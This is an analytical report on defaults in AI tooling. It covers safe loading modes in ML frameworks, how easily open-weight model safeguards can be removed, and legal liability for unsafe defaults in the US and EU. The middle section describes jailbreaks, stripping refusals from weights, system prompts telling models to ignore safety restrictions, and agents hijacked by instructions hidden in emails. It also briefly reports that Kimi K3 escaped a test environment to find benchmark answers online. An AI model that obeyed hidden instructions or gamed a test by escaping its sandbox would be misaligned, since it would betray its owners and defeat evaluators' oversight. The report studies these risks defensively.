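Digregorio and colleagues surveyed people who work with machine learning to find out how such settings affect their confidence. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact, and did not tell them the survey was about security. Sixty-two people completed it, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Participants saw four short pieces of code and rated how comfortable they would be running each to load a shared model.

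| Code shown | Average comfort out of 10 | Worried that the file could run code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

In addition, 39 of the 53 said that using a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable.

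Some of the extra comfort was justified, since both settings block common attacks. But only eight people still worried about code with Keras's safe mode on, and four of them were security specialists. About 91% of the non-specialists did not have this worry, even though the researchers had just found three flaws in that mode.

The word "safe" in a setting's name can make people too confident when the protection is on, but it may also make them more careful about turning it off. With the protection off, both frameworks allow a file to run code, yet 44 people noticed the danger in Keras and only 28 in PyTorch. Keras's "safe_mode=False" looks alarming even to someone who has never heard of pickle, while PyTorch's "weights_only=False" sounds like a technical detail.

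The survey can't isolate the effect of the name, because participants who saw PyTorch's restricted mode also learned that they would have to get the model's code separately, which may have worried them. The sample was small and not representative, and the questions measured comfort rather than behaviour. No one has tested whether people who trust a safe mode then open riskier files, which would resemble how the crowding-out studies suggest some people respond to opt-out donation.

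### Weighing the costs against the benefits

Broken programs are the most visible downside of PyTorch's change, and there are many individual reports of them. But neither PyTorch nor the academic studies counted how many programs broke or how many projects restored the old behaviour. It should be possible to count the public projects that restored it, because the edit leaves "weights_only=False" in their code.

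About 35% of the 753 security-related posts that Nguyen and colleagues analysed involved compatibility problems between files, frameworks or other software, more than any other category. They also recorded 85 instances of unsafe file loading. However, they selected their projects in January 2025, just before PyTorch's default changed, so the compatibility figure is weak evidence of that change's effects.

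Nobody seems to have measured the support work either. It included two rounds of messages to users, instructions for each kind of failure and a tool for finding affected code. Other projects then had to edit their own loading code and explain the errors to their users.

The loss of features is easier to estimate for trust_remote_code than for PyTorch. If Hugging Face banned custom code, the count by Siddiq and colleagues suggests that fewer than 2% of its models would be directly affected. The ban would mainly affect new designs, which are often what researchers most want to try. The present default is much milder than a ban because users can still choose to run the code.

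The benefits are even less certain, although there is good evidence of a threat. Digregorio and colleagues cite a three-month study of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models, and scans by the security company Protect AI that had flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious by April 2025. Such a count can include false alarms, as the harmless Keras models show. None of these figures measures how many people opened a malicious file or how many attacks the new PyTorch default has stopped.

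PyTorch's change still looks worthwhile. The restricted mode blocks the simplest attack by design, and people who save only weights lose almost nothing. It mainly inconveniences developers, who get an error message and can usually fix the problem with a small edit. Without the restriction, anyone who opens a malicious file may get no warning and could lose control of their computer.

The case for waiting 27 months is weaker. A warning period gives developers time to repair their files, as njzjz's project did, but PyTorch showed no warning for the first 21 months. It could have started the warnings when it introduced the option, or soon after fixing any early bugs, and changed the default more than a year sooner. The known flaws in the restricted mode are a poor reason for the delay, since even a flawed restriction stopped attacks that the old default allowed.

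Old versions remain a problem even when a maintainer handles the change well. Digregorio and colleagues looked at downloads of Keras in the three weeks after version 3.9, which fixed the first of the flaws they reported. The new version was the most downloaded, but the next two most downloaded were both from 2023, with about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Many of these downloads probably came from automated systems, which often keep installing the same version until somebody edits a configuration file.

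## Do an open model's built-in safeguards matter if users can remove them?

PyTorch's restricted mode protects the person opening a file, who rarely wants to run hidden code. A model's refusals, by contrast, partly restrain the user. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, so someone who wants help with a crime can remove the refusals first.

### Four safeguards, from easiest to hardest to remove

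A released model can come with up to four kinds of safeguard. The easiest to remove is the system prompt, text that the software places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Developers often recommend one, but the operator can delete or replace it. Some operators of exposed Ollama servers replaced it with one containing instructions to ignore safety restrictions.

An operator who leaves out recommended text may also be running a system that the developer never tested. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that maths scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by the model's Chinese developer, though the prompt only told the model how to lay out its answers.

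A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or what comes out. The best-known example came with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022. Its filter checked each finished picture and blacked out those it classed as sexual. Because the filter ran after the model had generated the picture, people could leave it out and get the same pictures uncensored.

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so users can't avoid them by leaving out a separate program. But anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals quickly and cheaply. Researchers have tried to make them more durable, but Casper, who works on such safeguards, says in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that progress so far has been very limited.

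The last safeguard a developer can use is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide little of that information even if it never refuses a request.

| Safeguard | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Deleting or replacing some text |
| Separate filter | Running the model without it |
| Trained refusals | Altering the weights, or downloading a copy that someone else has altered |
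| Missing knowledge | Collecting the missing material and training the model on it |

Once one person has altered a model's weights and uploaded the result to a hub, everybody else can download it as easily as the original. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared since OpenAI released it. If somebody trained missing knowledge back into a model, that version could spread in the same way.

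### How open models respond as released

A safeguard that is easy to remove can still work well for people who leave it in place. Government testers have found that the strength of these safeguards varies a lot between developers. In 2025 CAISI, part of NIST, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals. NIST reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested.

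Openness alone doesn't explain the gap. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists gpt-oss, also open-weight, among the US models in the study and reports compliance rates of 5 to 12% for those models. An open model can apparently refuse about as reliably as a closed one until someone alters it.

In July 2026 CAISI published its tests of GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. The testers ran the downloaded weights on their own servers with the developer's recommended settings and added no filters, as someone hosting the model might. They left the usual filters on for the closed American models. The comparison shows what people get by default, but it can't separate the effects of better training from those of better filtering.

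GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones.

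The exploit result suggests that someone who wants an exploit from GLM-5.2 may not need to remove its safeguards, as long as they don't say what the exploit is for. Security staff also write exploits to test their own systems, so a developer can't train a model to refuse every such request without making it less useful to them. GLM-5.2 is not unusual. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that its tests of recent open models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

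A model that refuses more isn't necessarily better, either. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also scores models on harmless requests about the same subjects, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. The index gives refusals more weight, but it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias, where people disagree about the right answer. Like CAISI, Artificial Analysis tests open models without separate filters.

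### The argument that removable safeguards are pointless

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects the argument that there is little point in building safeguards that attackers can remove. According to that argument, regulators might test a model with its safeguards in place and find it reasonably safe, but criminals would use a version without them. The safeguards would then inconvenience honest users without stopping criminals.

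One of MacCarthy's replies is that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their output. This reply is weak because the company that runs a closed model can reject a fine-tuning job or close an account, while the developer of an open model can do neither once people have the files.

MacCarthy's better reply is that even ordinary use of an open model carries risks. The argument that users can remove safeguards applies only to those who want to, and many of the people a safeguard protects have no reason to remove it.

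Protection against agent hijacking matters even if users can remove it. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document, and an agent that reads it carries them out as if they came from its owner. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading US models. In these simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried in 2026 hijacked GLM-5.2, though attacks developed specifically for it had some success. Owners have little reason to remove this protection, and attackers can't remove it because the model runs on someone else's computer.

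Refusals can also protect the person who is asking. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, mentions parents who accuse chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. Those cases involved well-known commercial chatbots, but an app built on an open model could do the same. A distressed teenager is unlikely to look for a version without refusals first.

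### What products inherit

Most people who use an open model through a product never see its weights. If the company that makes the product keeps the developer's version, the model's refusals stay in place and customers can't remove them. Services that offer many models to other programs seem to offer mostly ordinary versions. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found one model with its refusals removed among the 529 available on OpenRouter, a large service of this kind.

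An integrator can weaken refusals without meaning to. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its customer-service records and end up with one that refuses less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users did this by accident, and warns that standard tests often miss the change. Customers would then have less protection than the developer intended.

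Filters depend even more on the integrator, who has to run them. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) audited widely used Spaces, which are Hugging Face pages where people can try a model without installing it, and found any sign of safeguards in only 3% of them. A filter would have been useful there because visitors can't switch off a program that runs on someone else's server.

The same investigation weakens the claim that most users are harmless. Of the requests it monitored, partly through Spaces the investigators created, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. These figures show that in some settings a large share of ordinary visitors, who have altered nothing, are trying to harm someone. They don't describe users of open models in general, because the investigation was about sexual images made without consent.

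### Do small obstacles stop anyone?

A third reply to the argument from removability is that even a weak safeguard stops people who won't make an effort. As with organ donation, a little extra effort matters most to people with weak interest. A teenager making a cruel joke or someone acting in anger may lose interest before finding another model.

Refusals are getting easier to bypass. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where a user asked how to get round a model's refusals in order to make scam calls, and needed only one post to get a recommendation for a tool that removes them. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that separate filters are still useful against unsophisticated misuse, although people can trivially disable them. That is an expert judgement, and there seem to be no figures for how many people give up when a model refuses.

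Even an easily removed safeguard can get in the way of legitimate work. NPR's examples include cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The developer of one removal tool also objected to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and argued that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever". This is a reasonable objection to requiring everyone to use models with refusals, but a weaker objection to a default, which people with a good reason can still change.

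### How many downloads go to altered models?

An ordinary model's safeguards would protect very few people if nearly everyone downloaded altered models. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face in September 2025 for text models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that somebody had weakened their safeguards. The search found 8,608, about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site.

Those 8,608 altered models had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, though download figures were missing for 837 of them. One unaltered model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Altered models must therefore account for a small share of all downloads, though these figures aren't enough to calculate the percentage.

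Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the altered models and five ordinary ones. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts, and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. Some of the prompts tested rules specific to China or the European Union, so not all of the "unsafe" prompts were dangerous. The search terms also included "roleplay", which may have brought in models that people altered for fiction or companionship. Neither the prompt tests nor the download counts show how people used the models.

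Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Someone who runs a model on rented machines may download it again each time, which inflates the count. But the count leaves out people who alter their own copy, and one download can serve many people. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that criminals increasingly use altered models to power malicious services, so one criminal's download could serve every customer of such a service.

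NPR found that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 altered models made with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, describes tests in which such models had almost no guardrails left.

The small share of downloads suggests that most people and products use models with their refusals still in place, which is encouraging about accidents. It is much less reassuring about deliberate misuse, where the number of capable attackers matters more than their share of users. A few hundred attackers among millions of ordinary users would hardly show up in download figures.

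Hubs may have more influence over the supply of altered models than the number of models suggests, because nearly 86% of the recorded downloads came from twenty accounts. If Hugging Face removed or restricted those accounts, casual users would have more trouble finding an altered model. But other people could re-upload the files, and the developer quoted by NPR is already preparing in case hubs take such models down.

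### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons may still know the answers, so removing the refusals is dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether developers could avoid this danger by filtering the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford collaborated on the research.

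The researchers removed material related to biological hazards before training, then tried to restore the dangerous ability through adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training intended to make a model harmful. UK AISI reports that filtering resisted this more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. According to Casper, who worked on the experiments, the best earlier defences usually withstood a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most, where a step is one small update to the weights.

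Withstanding ten times as much is a large improvement, but it doesn't make the default permanent. Someone with the right material and enough computing power could presumably teach the model what it had missed. They would first have to find and recognise that material, though, and a person who needs a chatbot's help with biology may not be able to. Filtering also can't stop a model from using a dangerous document that its user supplies.

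Casper calls the work a proof of concept. Filtering the text of much of the web is expensive. A filter can also miss dangerous documents, which leaves the knowledge in the model, or remove too much, which makes the model worse at ordinary science. UK AISI notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering but have not published details of their methods or results.

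The Chinese company Moonshot has been more open about its results. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in October 2026, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with that data. Each model had three attempts to write a working exploit for each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

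| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 percentage points that the version without cuts had gained over Kimi K3, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement in hacking.

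The timing of the data removal may explain part of this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Andreas Maier (2026) explains that the company removed security data from two later stages of training, so the model kept whatever K3 had learned in its original pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data from the start.

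Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills. A model can be a good biology tutor without knowing how to make a weapon, but finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. According to Maier, Moonshot found that the model's hacking ability had grown along with general training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The comparison also doesn't measure how hard it would be to train the lost 9.5 points back in, which the biology experiments tested.

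An attacker might not bother, since DeepSeek's open model already scored higher on the same test. One developer's restraint does little to prevent misuse if people can download a more capable model from a competitor. Moonshot's stated aim takes this into account, because it rules out only open models that would be better at hacking than every existing model, open or closed. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, including organisations with old software that nobody has checked for years.

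That standard becomes weaker as other companies' models get better at hacking, because Moonshot can then release more dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues make a similar criticism of OpenAI, which fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks before its release and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. They say this judgement is "based on a moving target". If every developer compares its model with everyone else's, the accepted level of danger can keep rising without any company appearing to have raised it.

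### Accidental harm

A safety filter that is on by default protects users who keep the default settings about as well as one that nobody can switch off, provided that the filter works and the integrator keeps it. The large differences between models in CAISI's tests therefore matter a good deal, especially to a company choosing a model for an agent that will read strangers' emails. The company should also repeat the tests after any fine-tuning, which can remove protections without the company noticing.

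Reducing a model's dangerous skills may also reduce accidents. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 once escaped a test environment to find the answers to a benchmark online. An agent that is worse at breaking into systems is probably less likely to do so by mistake during an ordinary task, although Moonshot's comparison didn't measure this.

These are good reasons to ship safeguards. But the evidence comes from tests and simulations, so it doesn't show how often refusals and filters prevent accidents in practice.

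### Deliberate misuse

Trained refusals and filters do very little to stop someone who has decided to cause harm. Casper reports that offenders who make sexual images of children favour open models because they can run them on their own devices, with almost no chance of anyone checking the content. No default in the downloaded files is likely to stop them for long. Refusals may still deter people acting on impulse, a modest benefit that adds to the good reasons developers already have to include them.

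Of the four safeguards, only leaving knowledge out of training does much to hinder an attacker who has the weights. So far, the evidence that it works is good in biology and much weaker in hacking. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could become therefore has to test it with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

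That test is most useful before release. Afterwards, a developer can stop offering a dangerous model and publish a safer one. UK AISI thinks both steps can slow the dangerous model's spread, but the developer can't recall the copies people already have.

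## Who answers for an unsafe default under present law?

A developer can't recall a dangerous model from the people who downloaded it, but may still be legally responsible for how it was released. Although neither American nor European law has a single rule for default settings, regulators have several times treated a default as unlawful in itself, including when users could have changed it.

### A free app that shared people's photos

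FrostWire is a free program for swapping files directly between users' devices. In October 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company behind it and one of its managers, Angel Leon. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2011), installation of the Android version ended with a screen of boxes, already ticked, for pictures, videos, music and other files. Anyone who pressed "Done" without unticking them made almost all the photos and videos on their phone available to strangers.

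Someone who wanted to share only ten of their 200 photos had to share all 200, then withdraw the other 190 one at a time by tapping a lock icon that the app never explained.

The FTC also accused FrostWire's desktop version of misleading people about which downloads it shared. The charge against the Android app didn't depend on a false statement. The FTC called its design "unfair", which under American law requires three things:

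- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to. Shared files could expose people to identity theft or reveal intimate photographs.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury. The installation looked routine, and other file-sharing programs, including FrostWire's own desktop version, didn't share people's own files by default.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The FTC saw few benefits, and thought a safer default would have cost little programming time or money.

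The second condition was debatable because users had seen the boxes. An anonymous commenter on the FTC's consumer blog post *A Revealing P2P App*, who claimed to have tested the app, thought it unfair to pursue "a free beta app done by a team of volunteers". The commenter said that unsharing everything was easy, but conceded that unsharing most files while leaving a few shared was not. Computerworld's *FTC* reported that the FTC's chairman called the defaults "extremely difficult to change". In the FTC's view, a visible choice isn't enough if people don't understand what it does.

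FrostWire and its co-defendant, Leon, settled with the FTC, which announced that they could no longer use defaults likely to make people share files by accident and had to provide free upgrades that stopped the sharing. The settlement runs for 20 years, according to Kelley Drye's *Default Privacy Settings of Mobile App Draws FTC Scrutiny*. Neither defendant admitted breaking the law, and no court decided whether the default was unfair, so the case shows more about what the FTC was willing to pursue than about what a judge would accept.

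FrostWire may have been open source. It began in 2004 as an offshoot of LimeWire, an open-source program, and SourceForge, a site that hosts software projects, lists its source code under two open-source licences today. That doesn't establish which licence covered the Android app in 2011, and the FTC's complaint doesn't mention one. The FTC brought the case even though, as its complaint notes, the app was free.

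OpenCode's default of letting an agent run commands without asking would be a harder case. The possible injury is serious and a stricter preset would take little work to ship, but many programmers want an agent that doesn't interrupt them, and that benefit counts under the third condition.

The FTC may also need better evidence of injury than a scan provides. It accused D-Link of selling routers and cameras with weak security, including fixed passwords. In 2017 a federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC hadn't identified anyone whose data had been exposed. The judge allowed the FTC to try again, and D-Link settled in 2019.

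### Voice chat in Fortnite

In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million to settle several FTC allegations, only one of which was mainly about a default.

| What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Epic collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent | $275 million penalty |
| Epic left voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers | Chat must stay off until a parent or teenager turns it on |
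| Epic tricked players into purchases and charged them without permission | $245 million for refunds |

The $275 million was a penalty for breaking a children's privacy rule. The FTC challenged the chat default under the same ban on unfair practices that it applied to FrostWire's default, and it generally can't obtain a penalty for a first violation of that ban. Orrick's *6 Top Takeaways from the FTC’s $520 Million Landmark Epic Games Settlements* (2023) points out that the chat remedy also covers teenagers aged 13 to 17, whom the privacy rule does not protect.

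The evidence about what Epic knew was unusually strong. According to the FTC, employees had urged the company as early as 2017 to make voice chat opt-in, partly because of its effect on children. Epic left voice chat on by default despite reports of sexual harassment, and players had trouble finding the off switch it eventually added.

The FTC held Epic responsible for leaving chat on by default in Fortnite, which exposed children to harassment by other players. An AI server with no login by default similarly exposes its owner to other people's misconduct. But Epic ran Fortnite itself and could turn chat off for everyone, whereas the maintainer of an open tool can change the default only in the next version.

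### Privacy law and factory passwords

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has regulated defaults directly since 2018. Article 25 requires an organisation to handle, by default, only the personal data it needs for each purpose. It also forbids defaults that make someone's data accessible to an indefinite number of people without that person's intervention. In September 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because the company had made children's accounts public by default in 2020.

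Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires data protection by default, binds the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Someone who only publishes software normally isn't one. If a clinic runs a chatbot for patients on an Ollama server and accepts the default of no login, the clinic is the controller and could be fined, while Ollama's developers, who chose that default, probably could not.

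Britain and California make manufacturers responsible for secure defaults, but only in devices. Since April 2024, consumer devices sold in Britain that connect to the internet or a network have needed a password that is unique to each device or chosen by the user. California has required "reasonable" security in connected devices since 2020. A device that people can log into from outside the local network can meet that standard by having a unique factory password or by making the owner set a new one before first use.

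The British and California rules target the shared factory passwords that Mirai used to hijack cameras and recorders. Neither covers a program that people download separately. For example, the British rules bar a baby monitor from having LiteLLM's example key, "sk-1234", as its factory password, but they don't stop a company from using that key on the gateway to all its AI models. Only government lawyers can enforce California's law, so victims can't sue under it.

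### The Cyber Resilience Act

European Union law will soon apply to downloaded software too. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected hardware. Manufacturers must supply products "with a secure by default configuration", unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product. They must also protect products against unauthorised access, for example with a login, and turn on automatic security updates by default where applicable.

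The Act doesn't define "secure by default". It requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their own product and choose suitable protections, so not every program needs a login. Ollama, for example, could argue that a default installation doesn't need one because it accepts connections only from the same computer.

That argument would be weaker for the Docker version. The Act covers foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and Ollama publishes the command that opens the server to outside traffic. Under guidance the European Commission adopted in July 2026, summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), variants of a program that differ in their components or configuration count as separate products. Ollama therefore could not excuse an unsafe container by showing that the plain installation is safe.

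All this applies only to a manufacturer that supplies software in the course of a commercial activity. Supplying free software can count as commercial, for example if its maker uses it to earn money from other services, or requires personal data for reasons other than improving security or compatibility. According to Orrick, neither a donation link nor an option to buy support separately is enough under the guidance. Ollama may count as a manufacturer if it uses its free program to sell access to cloud models.

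Companies often publish a free "community version" alongside a paid one with almost the same code. Under the guidance, the company is a manufacturer for the paid version and an open-source steward for the free one. Individuals who publish a free version have no duties under the Act, and neither do people who contribute code to a project they don't control.

| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward |
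|---|---|---|
| Must ship secure defaults | Yes | No |
| Must have a policy for secure development and handling flaws | Yes, with detailed duties | Yes |
| Must report flaws that attackers are using | Yes | Only as far as it helps develop the software |
| Maximum fine for insecure products | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation or company, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards face lighter rules, which followed a campaign by open-source developers. These rules leave a large gap on defaults, because a steward must encourage secure development but needn't switch on any particular protection.

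Integrators, the businesses that build free components into their own commercial products, fill part of this gap. They must check each component with due care, and the product as a whole has to meet the requirements. A company that sells an appliance with an open model server inside can't excuse an open port by saying the server came that way. Integrators must also report any flaw they find in a component to its maintainers and, where applicable, share their fix.

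A hub becomes a distributor if it supplies software commercially, but not merely by hosting files on an open repository. As a distributor, it would have to check that the manufacturer had met certain formal requirements. Hosting can also count as the sustained support that makes an organisation a steward, so a hub's position may differ from project to project.

The Act fits models less well than the software around them. It defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers, so it is doubtful whether the Act covers a weights file on its own. The Act concerns protection against intrusion and similar threats, so it mostly does not address a model's refusals, which limit what the model will help with. A company that only runs a model for customers over the internet generally falls outside the Act, although other EU security rules may apply.

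Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report attacks and exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with a first notice due within 24 hours. The Act's rule on secure defaults applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from that rule unless somebody substantially modifies them. Under guidance on the Act, a new download of an old version doesn't count as a new product, so a program released in 2026 with a permissive default could lawfully remain available. Old versions of MongoDB and PyTorch posed the same problem. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects the authorities to refer to it.

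### The new Product Liability Directive

An injured person in the EU can seek compensation, which fines don't provide, under product liability law. This law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly includes software. Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung* reproduces a recital, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, which says that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The recital also says that "the mere source code of software" is information and not a product. Publishing the source probably doesn't take a working program outside the directive, but a court may have to decide whether tools that people download as code are products.

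The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but the old rules cover only products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither would have applied to a product released on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those the directive lists bear on defaults:

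- Instructions for installing the product count, so a manufacturer may have to answer for an unsafe command in its own guide.
- Courts consider how a product can be expected to interact with others, such as a model server with Docker.
- If a product exists to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts. This might cover a content filter or a scanner for malicious models.

A later, safer version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. Someone harmed by an old release of PyTorch would need more evidence than PyTorch's later change to its default.

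If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts presume that the product was defective, without the claimant having to prove it, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. An insecure default could trigger this presumption once the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements apply.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain losses.

| What happens | Does the directive cover the loss? |
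|---|---|
| A defective agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes |
| The same agent deletes a firm's customer records | No, because the data were for professional use |
| A stranger uses an open server and its owner gets a large bill | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A defective chatbot contributes to a user's medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |

Most of the exposed AI servers described earlier would fall in the second and third rows, so the directive would do little for their owners.

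Where the directive applies, an intruder's part in the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. A contract can't limit liability to the injured person either, so an "as is" software licence won't protect a manufacturer that is otherwise liable. Courts can reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault, and a manufacturer would probably argue this against an operator who ignored a clear warning to set a password.

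Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update while they still control the product, and being able to send updates counts as control. This could matter more for Ollama, which downloads its own updates on a laptop, than for a model file that its developer can't update remotely.

### Free software and late national laws

The directive does not apply to open-source software that people develop or supply "outside the course of a commercial activity". This protects an unpaid maintainer, but not everyone who gives software away, because free supply can still be commercial. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. The Cyber Resilience Act uses similar wording, but the Commission's guidance on that Act won't bind a court hearing a compensation claim. For the same free version, a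 company could conceivably be only a steward under the Act but a liable manufacturer under the directive.

A commercial integrator is liable for a defective component that it builds into its product, even if the volunteer who wrote the component is exempt. If a small software company made the component, the integrator can agree in advance not to recover damages from that company. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer. That could include a business that removes a model's refusals and sells access to the modified model.

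If the maker is outside the EU, an injured person can often claim compensation from the importer or the maker's official representative. A platform where consumers buy from traders may also have to pay in limited circumstances if it can't identify anyone else responsible. That rule is a poor fit for a hub that hosts free downloads, because its users usually aren't buying from a trader.

The directive's practical effect will depend on national laws, which governments must pass by 9 December 2026. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption by a member state around the beginning of 2026, and notes that Northern Ireland has the same deadline. Germany's government had approved a draft bill in December 2025, according to the *PLD Implementation Tracker*, while in France a parliamentary question about when a bill would appear was still unanswered. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing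 the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many governments were making little progress in June. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and would have to rely on existing national law.

### Open-source exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence unless their use is prohibited, high-risk (such as screening job applicants), or subject to disclosure rules (such as a chatbot that people might mistake for a human).

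General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have a narrower exemption. Their developers normally have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers of genuinely open models don't, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks, however they license the weights.

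A model can lose the exemption if it has a custom licence that restricts how people use, change or share it. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, so being able to download the weights isn't enough to determine whether Ergo qualifies.

None of these rules covers whether a model server should have a login. The duty to reduce systemic risk may affect trained refusals in the largest models, but it doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation.

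### Suing over a default in the United States

The FTC Act doesn't let individuals sue, so an American harmed by an unsafe default would usually rely on tort law, the rules on compensating people for harm. These rules vary by state, but the main options are negligence and product liability.

To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm as a result. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

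Suppose adding a login would take each of 10,000 operators five dollars' worth of time, so the burden, B, is $50,000. If one in 100 would otherwise suffer a break-in costing $2,000, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $2,000, or $200,000. That is more than the burden, so leaving out the login looks careless. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. The burden would also have to include programs that stop working, which were the main burden of PyTorch's change.

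Product liability law focuses more on the product than on the maker's conduct. In many states, a claimant alleging a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This is often easier when the claim concerns a default, because the software may already include the safer setting. PyTorch offered its restricted mode for 27 months before making it the default, so the alternative was clearly possible. Its developers could still have argued that switching earlier would have broken too many programs.

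### Is software a product?

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The traditional definition covers commercially distributed tangible goods, and other things distributed and used in a similar way.

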